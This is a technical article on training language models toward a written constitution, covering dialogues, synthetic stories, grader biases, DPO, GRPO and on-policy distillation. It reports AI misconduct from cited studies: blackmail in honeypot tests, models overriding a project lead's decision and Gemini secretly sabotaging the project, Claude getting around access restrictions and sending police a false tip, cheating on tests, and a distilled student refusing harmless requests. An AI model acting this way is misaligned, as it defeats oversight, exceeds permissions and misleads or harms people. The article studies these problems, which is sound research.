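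Fictional stories about AI addressed the other suspected cause, that Claude had been playing a part it knew from science fiction. In an early experiment, training on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow the constitution significantly reduced misalignment, although none of the stories dealt with blackmail or the other honeypots. A later set of about 12,000 stories described the AI character's thoughts as well as its actions. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI set boundaries or responded calmly to criticism. Adding these stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

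Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The document sets ran to hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than the advice dialogues. The two results do not show which method is better, because the 65% is the blackmail rate of a base model that had received only general SFT, while the 22% in the dialogue experiments is an average over three tests of a finished Claude model.

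A student might also learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing many experimental models. Those with better factual recall also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, but the models had trained on different amounts of data, so the correlation does not prove that knowing the constitution improved their behavior. The trained models also answered questions about "Claude's beliefs" differently from questions about their own, which suggests that they had not fully identified with the character.

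### Whether the gains last through RL

Training on documents and dialogues usually comes before RL, which could undo its effects. To test this, the researchers trained four versions of a small Claude model with RL on tasks that targeted harmlessness. One version had received only general SFT. The other three had trained on the constitutional documents and then each on a different dataset: general data, dialogues about avoiding harm, or dialogues about the model's own values. The versions that had trained on documents and high-quality dialogues kept their advantage throughout the RL run, and the researchers concluded that the earlier training and RL reinforced each other.

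This is good evidence that RL does not automatically erase what a student has learned from dialogues. But the RL in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the earlier training also encouraged. A run that rewards a student for passing software tests might work against that training if the student can pass them by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage it. RL also improved the student's recall of the constitution but not its answers to open-ended questions, and they could not explain why.

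### Training only on synthetic data

Anthropic trained a model on its documents after the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (Dearnaley, 2024) had proposed replacing all the human writing. Its title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that simple methods with more data and computing power usually beat clever engineering.

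Dearnaley argues that a model pretrained to predict human text learns to imitate deception and the pursuit of power. Later training makes such behaviour rarer but leaves the model capable of it, and Dearnaley cites a proof that a suitable prompt can then bring it back. Later training can at most make the necessary prompt longer. If the model had never seen an AI behave badly, a prompt would have to teach it the idea from scratch.

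In the simplest version of the proposal, every character in the training data cares about the well-being of all humanity. Dearnaley rejects this version because real people are not like that. A model trained on such data would never have encountered the kind of people it was supposed to serve, and might misunderstand them, try to change them or decide that they were impostors.

The revised version includes realistic people, with their faults, and AIs that always behave well. Tags mark whether text comes from an AI or a person, and another tag marks passages where an AI quotes someone. The model can therefore learn that a starving man with a carving knife may rob a stranger, while a narrator in the AI's voice explains what is wrong with the robbery. The developers keep the finished model in the AI's role when people use it.

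The data would have to replace much of what a model now learns from the web. Dearnaley accepts that producing it would take a vast amount of work but expects AI to do most of it. However, that AI would itself have learned from human text, and the experiments on subliminal learning give some reason to think it could pass on traits that no reader of the data would notice.

Other objections concern what the student would learn even from flawless data. If the developers choose dialogues that people approve of, the student may learn to seek approval, which is a familiar failure of RL from human feedback. Training on chosen dialogues instead of using RL does not avoid this problem, because both methods can favour the same responses. An agent that keeps learning after training may also acquire new goals. For example, an agent asked to make money legally might conclude that it should hide its methods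 from the user, who would object to them. Training on dialogues can give the agent good habits, but it may not determine how the agent later reinterprets them.

Anthropic's results support the milder idea that text about well-behaved AIs changes what a model expects an AI to do. They do not test Dearnaley's stronger claim, because the Claude models had still learned about bad behaviour from human text. Dearnaley would predict the remaining blackmail rate of 19% for a model trained that way, but having too few documents could also explain it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the rate was still falling as they added more.

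### Results outside the original tests

Anthropic has applied these methods to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this result comes from a particular set of tests and does not guarantee safety elsewhere. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and say other companies may get different results with their own models and training systems.

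Later tests justify this caution. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for new scenarios in which current models misbehave. In one, the model works on a fictional research project that will remove another model's ability to report on its own states. The project leader has overruled the working model's objections. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. In each case the model told the team what it had done. None of the Claude models secretly sabotaged the project, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs.

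The instruction that worked best in the earlier experiments was to be open and leave the final decision to people. In this scenario the Claude models were consistently open but often overrode people's decision. The figures shouldn't be used to rank models, since Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and developed this scenario largely against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the figures do show that a model can score almost perfectly on the old dilemmas and still act without authority in a new one.

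Claude has also taken unintended actions during more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

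Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

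A model that understood the reasons for those rules should have seen that a false tip to the police was also unacceptable. But this case is not a fair test of the advice dialogues, because Anthropic adopted them after Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released Claude models trained on the scenarios resembling the honeypots. That training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Other changes between the models may explain some of that difference.

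The October cases reveal a gap in the honeypot tests. The honeypots present a dramatic conflict with an obviously villainous option, but a model that uses a link shortener to finish a search may not encounter anything that looks like an ethical decision. Syzov (2026) writes in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report on the disclosures, that Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. The gap that Kutasov and colleagues found in Claude 4's training also involved tools, so better dialogues had evidently not closed it completely.

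### Choices in building a set of dialogues

The dialogues should cover more kinds of situation than the developers can list by hand. Anthropic has Claude write broad categories first, then subcategories, and then several items within each. This produces more varied data than repeating one prompt thousands of times, but a model's output still repeats some patterns. Anthropic had to tell Claude not to name its characters Chen or Sarah, and not to begin every system prompt with "You are".

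The dialogues should also vary in format. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The student improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were useless for the request and the user's message stayed the same. Given the October cases, a team training an agent should also include routine jobs in which the only temptation is a convenient way around a restriction.

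The answers should include their reasons in the text that the user reads. Anthropic generated its dialogues this way, with the model's separate private reasoning switched off. Training on such answers could make the student preachy or reluctant to commit itself. In one published example, a security architect for a power grid asks what limit to set on automatic defensive measures. The assistant gives a long and thoughtful answer but declines to recommend a number. That may be right for a power grid, but a student trained on thousands of similar answers might also decline to give a number for ordinary questions, such as how long to boil an egg. The developers should mix in questions that deserve a direct answer and check that the student still gives one.

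Filtering works best after rewriting, when there are good answers to keep. Anthropic's document process follows this order and ends by scoring documents for consistency with the constitution. If a general preference model does the scoring, people should first grade a sample from the same setting and see whether the model's scores agree with theirs. They should also read some of the rejected dialogues to check whether the filter is removing careful answers along with bad ones.

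Finally, the developers need tests that differ from the training data in form as well as wording. In the estate agency dialogue, the user has the manager's password and asks for advice. A good way to test the same principle is to give the student access to the agency's computer, ask it to get the letter approved by Friday, and leave the password in a file that the student will find. If the developers later train on similar scenarios, they should write a new test, because a good score on the old one may no longer mean that the student will behave well in other situations.

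## Grading the student's whole responses

When a student is trained on grades, it writes its own responses and a grader scores each complete one, whereas dialogues show the student what its teacher would write. The grader can be the teacher or a reward model, which is trained on a teacher's or people's judgements to give scores. What the student learns depends on the form of the grade, how the developers use it to update the student, and the grader's errors.

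### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest grade is a single score, such as 2 out of 10 for the letter about the cellar. It takes one call to the grader and works well for sorting a large set of responses quickly. But the score combines honesty, tone and completeness, so a letter's polish can offset the points it loses for hiding the flooding.

In a comparison, the grader chooses the better of two responses. This suits qualities that are hard to put on a scale, such as tact, and can pick up differences too small to change a score out of 10. It also takes more grader calls than scoring each response, since four letters make six pairs, or twelve calls if the grader sees each pair in both orders. A comparison can't show whether either response is acceptable, because the grader may be choosing between two evasive letters. Developers often train a reward model on many comparisons, as Anthropic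 did for Constitutional AI, so that each new response needs only one score.

A rubric splits the judgement into separate criteria. For the letter to the buyer, the developers might choose four: it discloses the spring flooding (weight 5), it invents no facts (4), it mentions the pump (2) and it is polite (1). The score is the weighted share of criteria that the letter passes:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

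Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the letter passes it and 0 if not. The letter that says "dry all summer" invents nothing and is polite, so it scores 5/12, or 0.42. That is high for a letter that misleads the buyer. The developers can see from the criteria why it scored that much, and can make disclosure a condition for getting any score. The problem would be harder to work out from a single grade of 4 out of 10. Rubrics are worth the extra work when the written standard can be divided into parts that a grader can check from the response alone. Their weakness is that a response gets no credit for good qualities the rubric doesn't list.

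### From grades to updates

Suppose the student writes four letters for the seller, and the grader gives them 2, 5, 5 and 8.

The developers can keep the letter that scored 8, or every letter above some cut-off, and run SFT on the letters they kept. This is easy to set up, but the student learns nothing from the letter that scored 2. It also can't learn anything that wasn't already in one of its letters, as with Anthropic's filtered scenarios.

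Forming pairs makes use of the bad letter too. The letter that scored 8 becomes the preferred response $y_w$, and the one that scored 2 becomes the rejected response $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and collaborators introduced in 2023, trains the student on such pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

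Here $x$ is the request, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the student gives a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the student made before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred letter and halves that of the rejected one, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall while the preferred letter becomes less likely, as long as the rejected letter loses probability faster. Developers should therefore track both probabilities.

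In RL, the scores themselves determine the size of the update. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same prompt and computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The four letters have a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.12, so their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the best letter more likely and the worst less likely, while the two letters that scored 5 have no effect.

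If all four letters get the same score, whether 9 or 2, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from them. (Developers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1 produce the same advantages as 2, 5, 5 and 8, so a difference that is only noise in the grader can change the student as much as a real one.

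### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Equal scores are the extreme case of a problem analyzed by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They proved that RL is slow whenever a reward model gives similar scores to the responses the student is likely to write, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy here is the share of response pairs the reward model ranks correctly, and reward variance is the variance of its scores across the student's own responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long.

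They tested this on a student with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the true measure of quality. Five ordinary reward models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the student's responses. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Quality rose significantly more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), an imperfect reward model worked better than the true scores. With longer training, though, quality levelled off sooner under an imperfect model and could fall.

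The main experiments used an RL method that subtracts the average of the other responses' scores from each response's score but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which should offset much of the problem in this artificial case, where the squeezed scores are still exact. Dividing can't help when a grader rounds to whole numbers and gives every letter a 9, or when the grader's noise is larger than the remaining differences.

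The spread of the scores matters much less for filtering responses or forming pairs. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice for picking the highest-scoring of several responses, because only the order of the scores matters. DPO also uses only which response in each pair scored higher. A grader whose scores are close together may therefore be good enough for these two uses but a poor choice for RL.

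### Rubrics from teacher and student responses

One way to keep the scores apart is to write criteria about what the student currently gets wrong. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, do this with a method called ROPD, which needs only the teacher's text. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The teacher writes four responses and the student writes eight.
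2. The teacher compares the two sets and writes between 4 and 12 weighted criteria, based on what its own responses have and the student's lack.
3. In separate calls, the teacher checks each student response against each criterion, without seeing its own responses or being told who wrote the one it is checking.
4. The weighted pass rate becomes the reward, and GRPO updates the student.

A criterion can't distinguish between the eight responses if they all pass it or all fail it. The teacher writes new criteria from the student's latest responses, so the rubric can change as the student improves.

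In one example, the student had to find when 2024 divides $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$. It never does, because the expression is always odd. One response was partly right but lacked the general argument, while another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The teacher's single scores for them were 0.70 and 0.55. Under the rubric they scored 0.77 and 0.23, because the second response passed only the criterion for stating a final answer. The wider gap helps when noise might otherwise reverse their order, or when other responses score between them. It does not alone produce a larger update. If these two responses were the whole group, GRPO would give them advantages of 1 and −1 under either form of grade.

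On a 2024 mathematics competition, ROPD raised the student's score from 24.2% to 65.0%, while single scores from the same teacher raised it to 62.5%. Rubrics based on the prompt alone, or on only one of the two sets of responses, did slightly worse than single scores, at 60.8% to 62.3%. When the teacher wrote one response instead of four, ROPD's result fell to 47.1%, probably because the criteria penalised valid solutions that took a different route. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, ROPD reached 84.9% and single scores 84.5%, which is little evidence of an advantage outside mathematics.

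Whole-response grades can still help when the teacher's token probabilities are available. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), RL with rubric scores gave better final results on three benchmarks than on-policy distillation, even when the distilling teacher could see the rubric.

### Measured errors of model graders

Graders sometimes choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had language models compare pairs of answers, then swapped the order. Some verdicts changed even when they repeated the question without swapping, so they subtracted that share. Swapping changed a further 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two models from 2024, but at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026.

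Other recent results are less reassuring. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four graders picked the better of two summaries, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order for 908 pairs of summaries, and for 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. These figures include changes due to chance, and the summaries may have been close in quality. But one student's responses to the same prompt are often close in quality too, so a team using comparisons should not assume that order no longer affects the verdicts.

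The usual remedy is to ask the grader to compare each pair in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) combined this with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels by 11.5 points to 69.5%. Asking in both orders doubles the number of calls. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) points out that counting disagreements as ties also discards any real preference the grader had in those pairs.

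**Length and formatting.** In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked medical answers, and an answer twice as long tended to place 1.31 positions higher out of eight. The longer answers may also have been more complete, and physicians had not finished checking them. Soumik's test is better controlled, because it compared answers with expanded versions that should have been no better. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 models penalised padding, even in the better answer. A team therefore has to measure whether its own grader favours longer or shorter answers.

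Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of five graders strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. A student trained with such a grader might start using headings even in a letter to a house buyer.

Ansari and colleagues also compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did, by 1.22 positions on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric made little difference. Hiding the names didn't explain the gap either, since it was slightly smaller when the graders could see who had written each answer.

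The preference extends to related models. Awuni and colleagues found that older open models supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other graders did, even though no model graded its own text. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the grader.

In RL, a bonus that applies equally to all of a student's responses cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. But some responses may sound more like the grader than others, which would reward the student for imitating the grader's style. When a team uses the same grader to compare its student with unrelated models, the bonus doesn't cancel and can make the student look better than it is.

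**Confident mistakes.** A grader's confidence is a poor guide to which grades need checking. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on hard pairs of answers, one correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly about 50% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right 77% of the time, with a gap of 12 points. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had seven open models grade science answers against rubric items. Average accuracy was roughly 70% to 78%, but 86% of the confidence values were above 0.8. A person who checked only the grades with confidence below 0.8 would miss many of the mistakes.

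A second grader may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The human raters had disagreed on many of these cases, so some may be matters of opinion. Even so, the automatic graders agreed with one another more than with people on all seven sets of graded ratings.

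Several graders can still help if the developers take their disagreements into account. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a student with rubric scores from five graders. A plain average of the scores did no better than the best single grader. Giving more weight to confident graders and dropping the responses that the graders disagreed about did better than any one grader alone on two tests. But dropping those responses cannot remove an error that all the graders share.

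### Checking a grader against people

Before training, people should grade a few hundred of the current student's responses, several for each prompt, without seeing the grader's scores. Responses from a public dataset are a poor substitute. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the trained reward model with the highest accuracy on such responses (76%) had the lowest accuracy on the student's own responses (59%). Soumik's agreement rates, based on 400 comparisons, were uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so a much smaller sample will reveal only large faults in the grader.

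At least two people should grade part of the sample independently. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two annotators, who agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. When people disagree that often, a grader that matches one of them 70% of the time may be doing as well as can be expected. If people disagree about what the written standard means, the developers should settle that before blaming the grader.

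The developers can then compare the grader with the human labels in three ways: how often it ranks two responses to the same prompt correctly, how far its average score is from people's, and how much its scores vary within a prompt. Scoring every response too high or too low by the same amount does little harm in RL, but it can make a filter with a fixed cut-off keep bad responses or discard good ones. For one set of essays by English learners, Rao and Callison-Burch report that 36.3% of people's ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for any of the five graders in their main comparison. Keeping only the essays that a grader placed in those levels would have discarded most of the essays that people rated highly.

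The developers should also regrade some responses after changing only the order, length, formatting or tone. They should regrade some unchanged responses as well, to see how many verdicts change by chance.

People need to grade a sample of new responses in every round of training. Part of the sample should be random, to give a fair estimate of quality. The rest should come from the responses the grader scores highest, because RL makes these more common and the grader's mistakes on them do the most damage. If the grader's scores keep rising but people's ratings don't, the developers should stop the run and read the responses the grader has been rewarding.

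They should also record how many prompts produce identical scores and the average response length. The human labels from these checks must stay out of the grader's prompt and training data, or they can no longer be used to test it independently.

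## Scoring the student's responses token by token

On-policy distillation replaces the single grade for a letter with a score for every token the student wrote. The developers must decide how the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities should change the student.

### Why the student should write the text

The argument for training on the student's own text is older than language models. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied learners that imitate an expert over $n$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. A learner trained only on the expert's runs, with an error rate of $\epsilon$ on those runs, can have a total loss of order $\epsilon n^2$ in the worst case. This is because it has $n$ chances to make a first mistake, and each could lead it into situations the expert never encountered,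 where it could then make mistakes at every remaining step.

They saw this in a racing game, in which a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space and a simple model learned to steer from the screen image. More laps of the person's driving didn't help, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. The researchers then used their method DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model drives, the person supplies the right steering for each situation the model reaches, and the model retrains on these labels and all the earlier ones. After 15 rounds, the model no longer fell off the track.

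With DAgger, the extra loss is at most about $u\epsilon n$, where $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. This is of order $\epsilon n$ only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $n$ and the advantage disappears. The learner must also be able to reach a low error rate in those situations, which can take a number of rounds roughly proportional to $n$. After writing "dry all summer" in a letter, a model can still correct itself by mentioning the spring floods in the next clause, but it has fewer ways to recover once it has sent the letter.

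With SFT, error grows quadratically only in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the error from imitating recorded runs can grow only in proportion to $n$. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one model handles every step and can represent the expert exactly, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. Without further assumptions, asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches can't improve on this.

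A language model teacher rarely meets those conditions, because it samples its tokens and sometimes samples a bad one. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a teacher that may slip at random at each step, and a student that should match the teacher without its slips. If the teacher slips on 1% of tokens, only about one in 23,000 responses of 1,000 tokens contains no slips. The number of recorded responses the student needs can grow exponentially with response length, but with a variant of on-policy distillation, the number of rounds grows only polynomially.

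In their experiments, on-policy training did much better than SFT when the teacher was noisy and about as well when it was not. But the noise was severe. In the test with grade-school math problems, they sampled the teacher at a temperature of 4, far above normal use. Their own variant also did better than standard on-policy distillation, so the results are stronger evidence for training on the student's text than for the usual algorithm.

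### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two forms:

$$\text{forward: } D(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_a \pi_T(a)\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} \qquad \text{reverse: } D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_T(a)}$$

Here $\pi_T(a)$ and $\pi_\theta(a)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give token $a$ after the same prefix. Both forms are zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. Forward KL weights each difference by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives very low probability to a token the teacher often produces. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight, so it is large when the student often produces a token that is very unlikely under the teacher.

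Suppose the student has written "In spring the cellar is", and only "dry", "wet" and "cool" can come next. The student gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the teacher gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, reverse KL is 0.7 ln 7 + 0.2 ln 0.25 + 0.1 ln 1, or about 1.08 nats. Forward KL is 0.1 ln(1/7) + 0.8 ln 4 + 0.1 ln 1, or about 0.91 nats.

SFT on a teacher's text minimises forward KL on prefixes the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation often uses reverse KL, which developers can estimate from the tokens the student samples.

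### The algorithm

Thinking Machines describes a simple version in four steps:

1. The developers set up a teacher whose token probabilities they can read. Its weights stay fixed.
2. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the system records the log-probability the student gave each token it chose.
3. The teacher processes the same responses and returns its own log-probability for each of those tokens.
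4. The system subtracts the student's figure from the teacher's and uses the difference as the token's advantage in an RL update.

The updated student then writes new responses, and the process repeats from step 2. For token $y_t$ in a response to prompt $x$, the advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student samples "dry", the score is ln(0.1/0.7), or about −1.95, and the update makes "dry" less likely. If it samples "wet", the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about +1.39. "Cool" scores zero. Since the student samples "dry" 70% of the time and "wet" 20% of the time, the average score is about −1.08. This is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising the average score lowers the divergence.

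Scoring takes little compute because the teacher generates no text and needs only one pass over each response. The teacher can also score an unfinished response. Even when a grader would give every letter a 9, the tokens still get useful scores wherever the two models' predictions differ.

The score measures the probability the teacher assigns to a token, not whether the token is correct. Thinking Machines gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the cubes melt, but the student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger model that solves the puzzle correctly, gave poor scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because it was entirely predictable from the preceding text. A team that wants to know whether the answers are right still has to check them separately.

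Each score here concerns only the next token. In sequence-level distillation, the update for a token also depends on how closely the two models' predictions match over the rest of the response. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, found that this dependence can badly distort a student's behaviour. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful, with a teacher that refused 17.5% of the harmless ones. With sequence-level distillation, the student ended up refusing nearly all the harmless requests. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the models' predictions match on how to continue one, while a helpful answer has many more tokens on which they can differ. With token-level scoring, the student's refusal rates moved towards the teacher's for both harmful and harmless requests.

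### Tokens the student rarely writes

A negative score for "dry" raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so if a token is very unlikely, its logit barely rises. Averaged over many samples, the logit of token $a$ changes in proportion to the first expression below. The second expression gives the change when developers minimise forward KL instead.

$$\text{reverse: } \pi_\theta(a)\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} + D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\right] \qquad \text{forward: } \pi_T(a)-\pi_\theta(a)$$

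| Next token | Student | Teacher | Score if sampled | Average change, reverse KL | Average change, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| wet | 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.60 |
| cool | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.11 | 0 |

The two forms give similar updates here. But suppose the student gives "wet" a probability of 0.001 and "dry" 0.899, while the teacher's probabilities stay the same. The models now disagree more, but the change for "wet" under reverse KL falls to about 0.009. Under forward KL it is about 0.80, roughly ninety times as large.

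*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao et al., 2026) shows that a single update can even move a token's probability in the wrong direction. For example, the student in the table could have a teacher that instead gives "cool" a probability of 0.01 and "wet" 0.89. If the student samples "cool", the update lowers that token's logit and raises the other two, but it raises "dry" three and a half times as much as "wet". Because probabilities must add up to 1, "dry" becomes more likely and "wet" less likely, although the teacher gives "wet" a much higher probability than "dry".

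This problem remains even with access to the teacher's full distribution if the developers still minimise reverse KL. Strauss and colleagues tested this with 96 Python functions that appeared after the student, a small Qwen2.5 model, was released. The student had to complete programs by naming the right function, and the researchers looked at cases where it initially gave the first token of the name a probability of at most 0.001. With forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student quickly learned to name the right function as often as the teacher did. It learned much more slowly with reverse KL alone, even though the calculation covered the whole vocabulary.

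Reverse KL worked as well as forward KL, or better, when the student already had some of the skill. Strauss and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics problems that they could sometimes solve, using teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Reverse KL's advantage grew with the teacher's size. Forward KL pushes the student most strongly towards tokens to which it gives a low probability, so it may teach the student to start arguments that it can't finish. Reverse KL favours good solutions to which the student already gives a fairly high probability.

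Zhang and colleagues describe a failure that begins with the end-of-response token. Token positions affect one another's updates because they share the model's weights. In one batch, the end-of-response token had a score of −22.5 and accounted for nearly a third of the influence that 200 positions had on one another's updates. Such a score makes the student less likely to end a response in its usual way, but doesn't teach it how the teacher ends one. With continued training, the responses became long and repetitive, although the two models still agreed closely about the likely next tokens. A high overlap ratio therefore does not guarantee that a run is going well.

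Starting with SFT on the teacher's responses can help, as it can with a dissimilar teacher. Zhang and colleagues also switched to forward KL at positions where the student gave the teacher's preferred tokens too little probability. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in coding, compared with scoring only the sampled tokens.

For the cellar letter, a team should first find out how often the student discloses the flooding. If it almost never does, the team needs example letters or forward KL. If it does so in one letter out of five, scoring the tokens it samples may be enough.

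### Cost and results

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with RL. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already trained on teachers' responses and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. On a coding test, the student's score rose from 42.0% to 52.9% with RL and to 60.3% with distillation.

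The comparison used only mathematics and coding prompts, and a strong teacher was already available. A team that has to create the teacher first will save much less. The Qwen team also argues that distillation enabled the student to solve a wider range of problems. Its evidence is that the share of AIME 2024 problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation but didn't change with RL. However, the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

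Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with its own training system. SFT on responses to 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 60% on the same competition, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. The company extrapolated from the SFT run to estimate that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. SFT would then take about 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the SFT data already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write it. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation, because nobody ran the longer SFT.

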